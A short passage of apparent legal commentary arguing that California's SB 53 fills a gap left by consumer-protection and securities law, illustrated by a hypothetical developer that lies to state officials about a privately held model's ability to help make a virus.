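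Consumer-protection and securities laws mainly protect customers and investors, and none of them requires a developer to publish a framework or report its safety test results. Suppose a privately held developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use and falsely assures state officials that the model can't help anyone make a virus. SB 53 forbids that statement, but a state relying on consumer-protection or securities law would struggle to bring a case, because no customer has bought the model and the company's few investors may know the truth.
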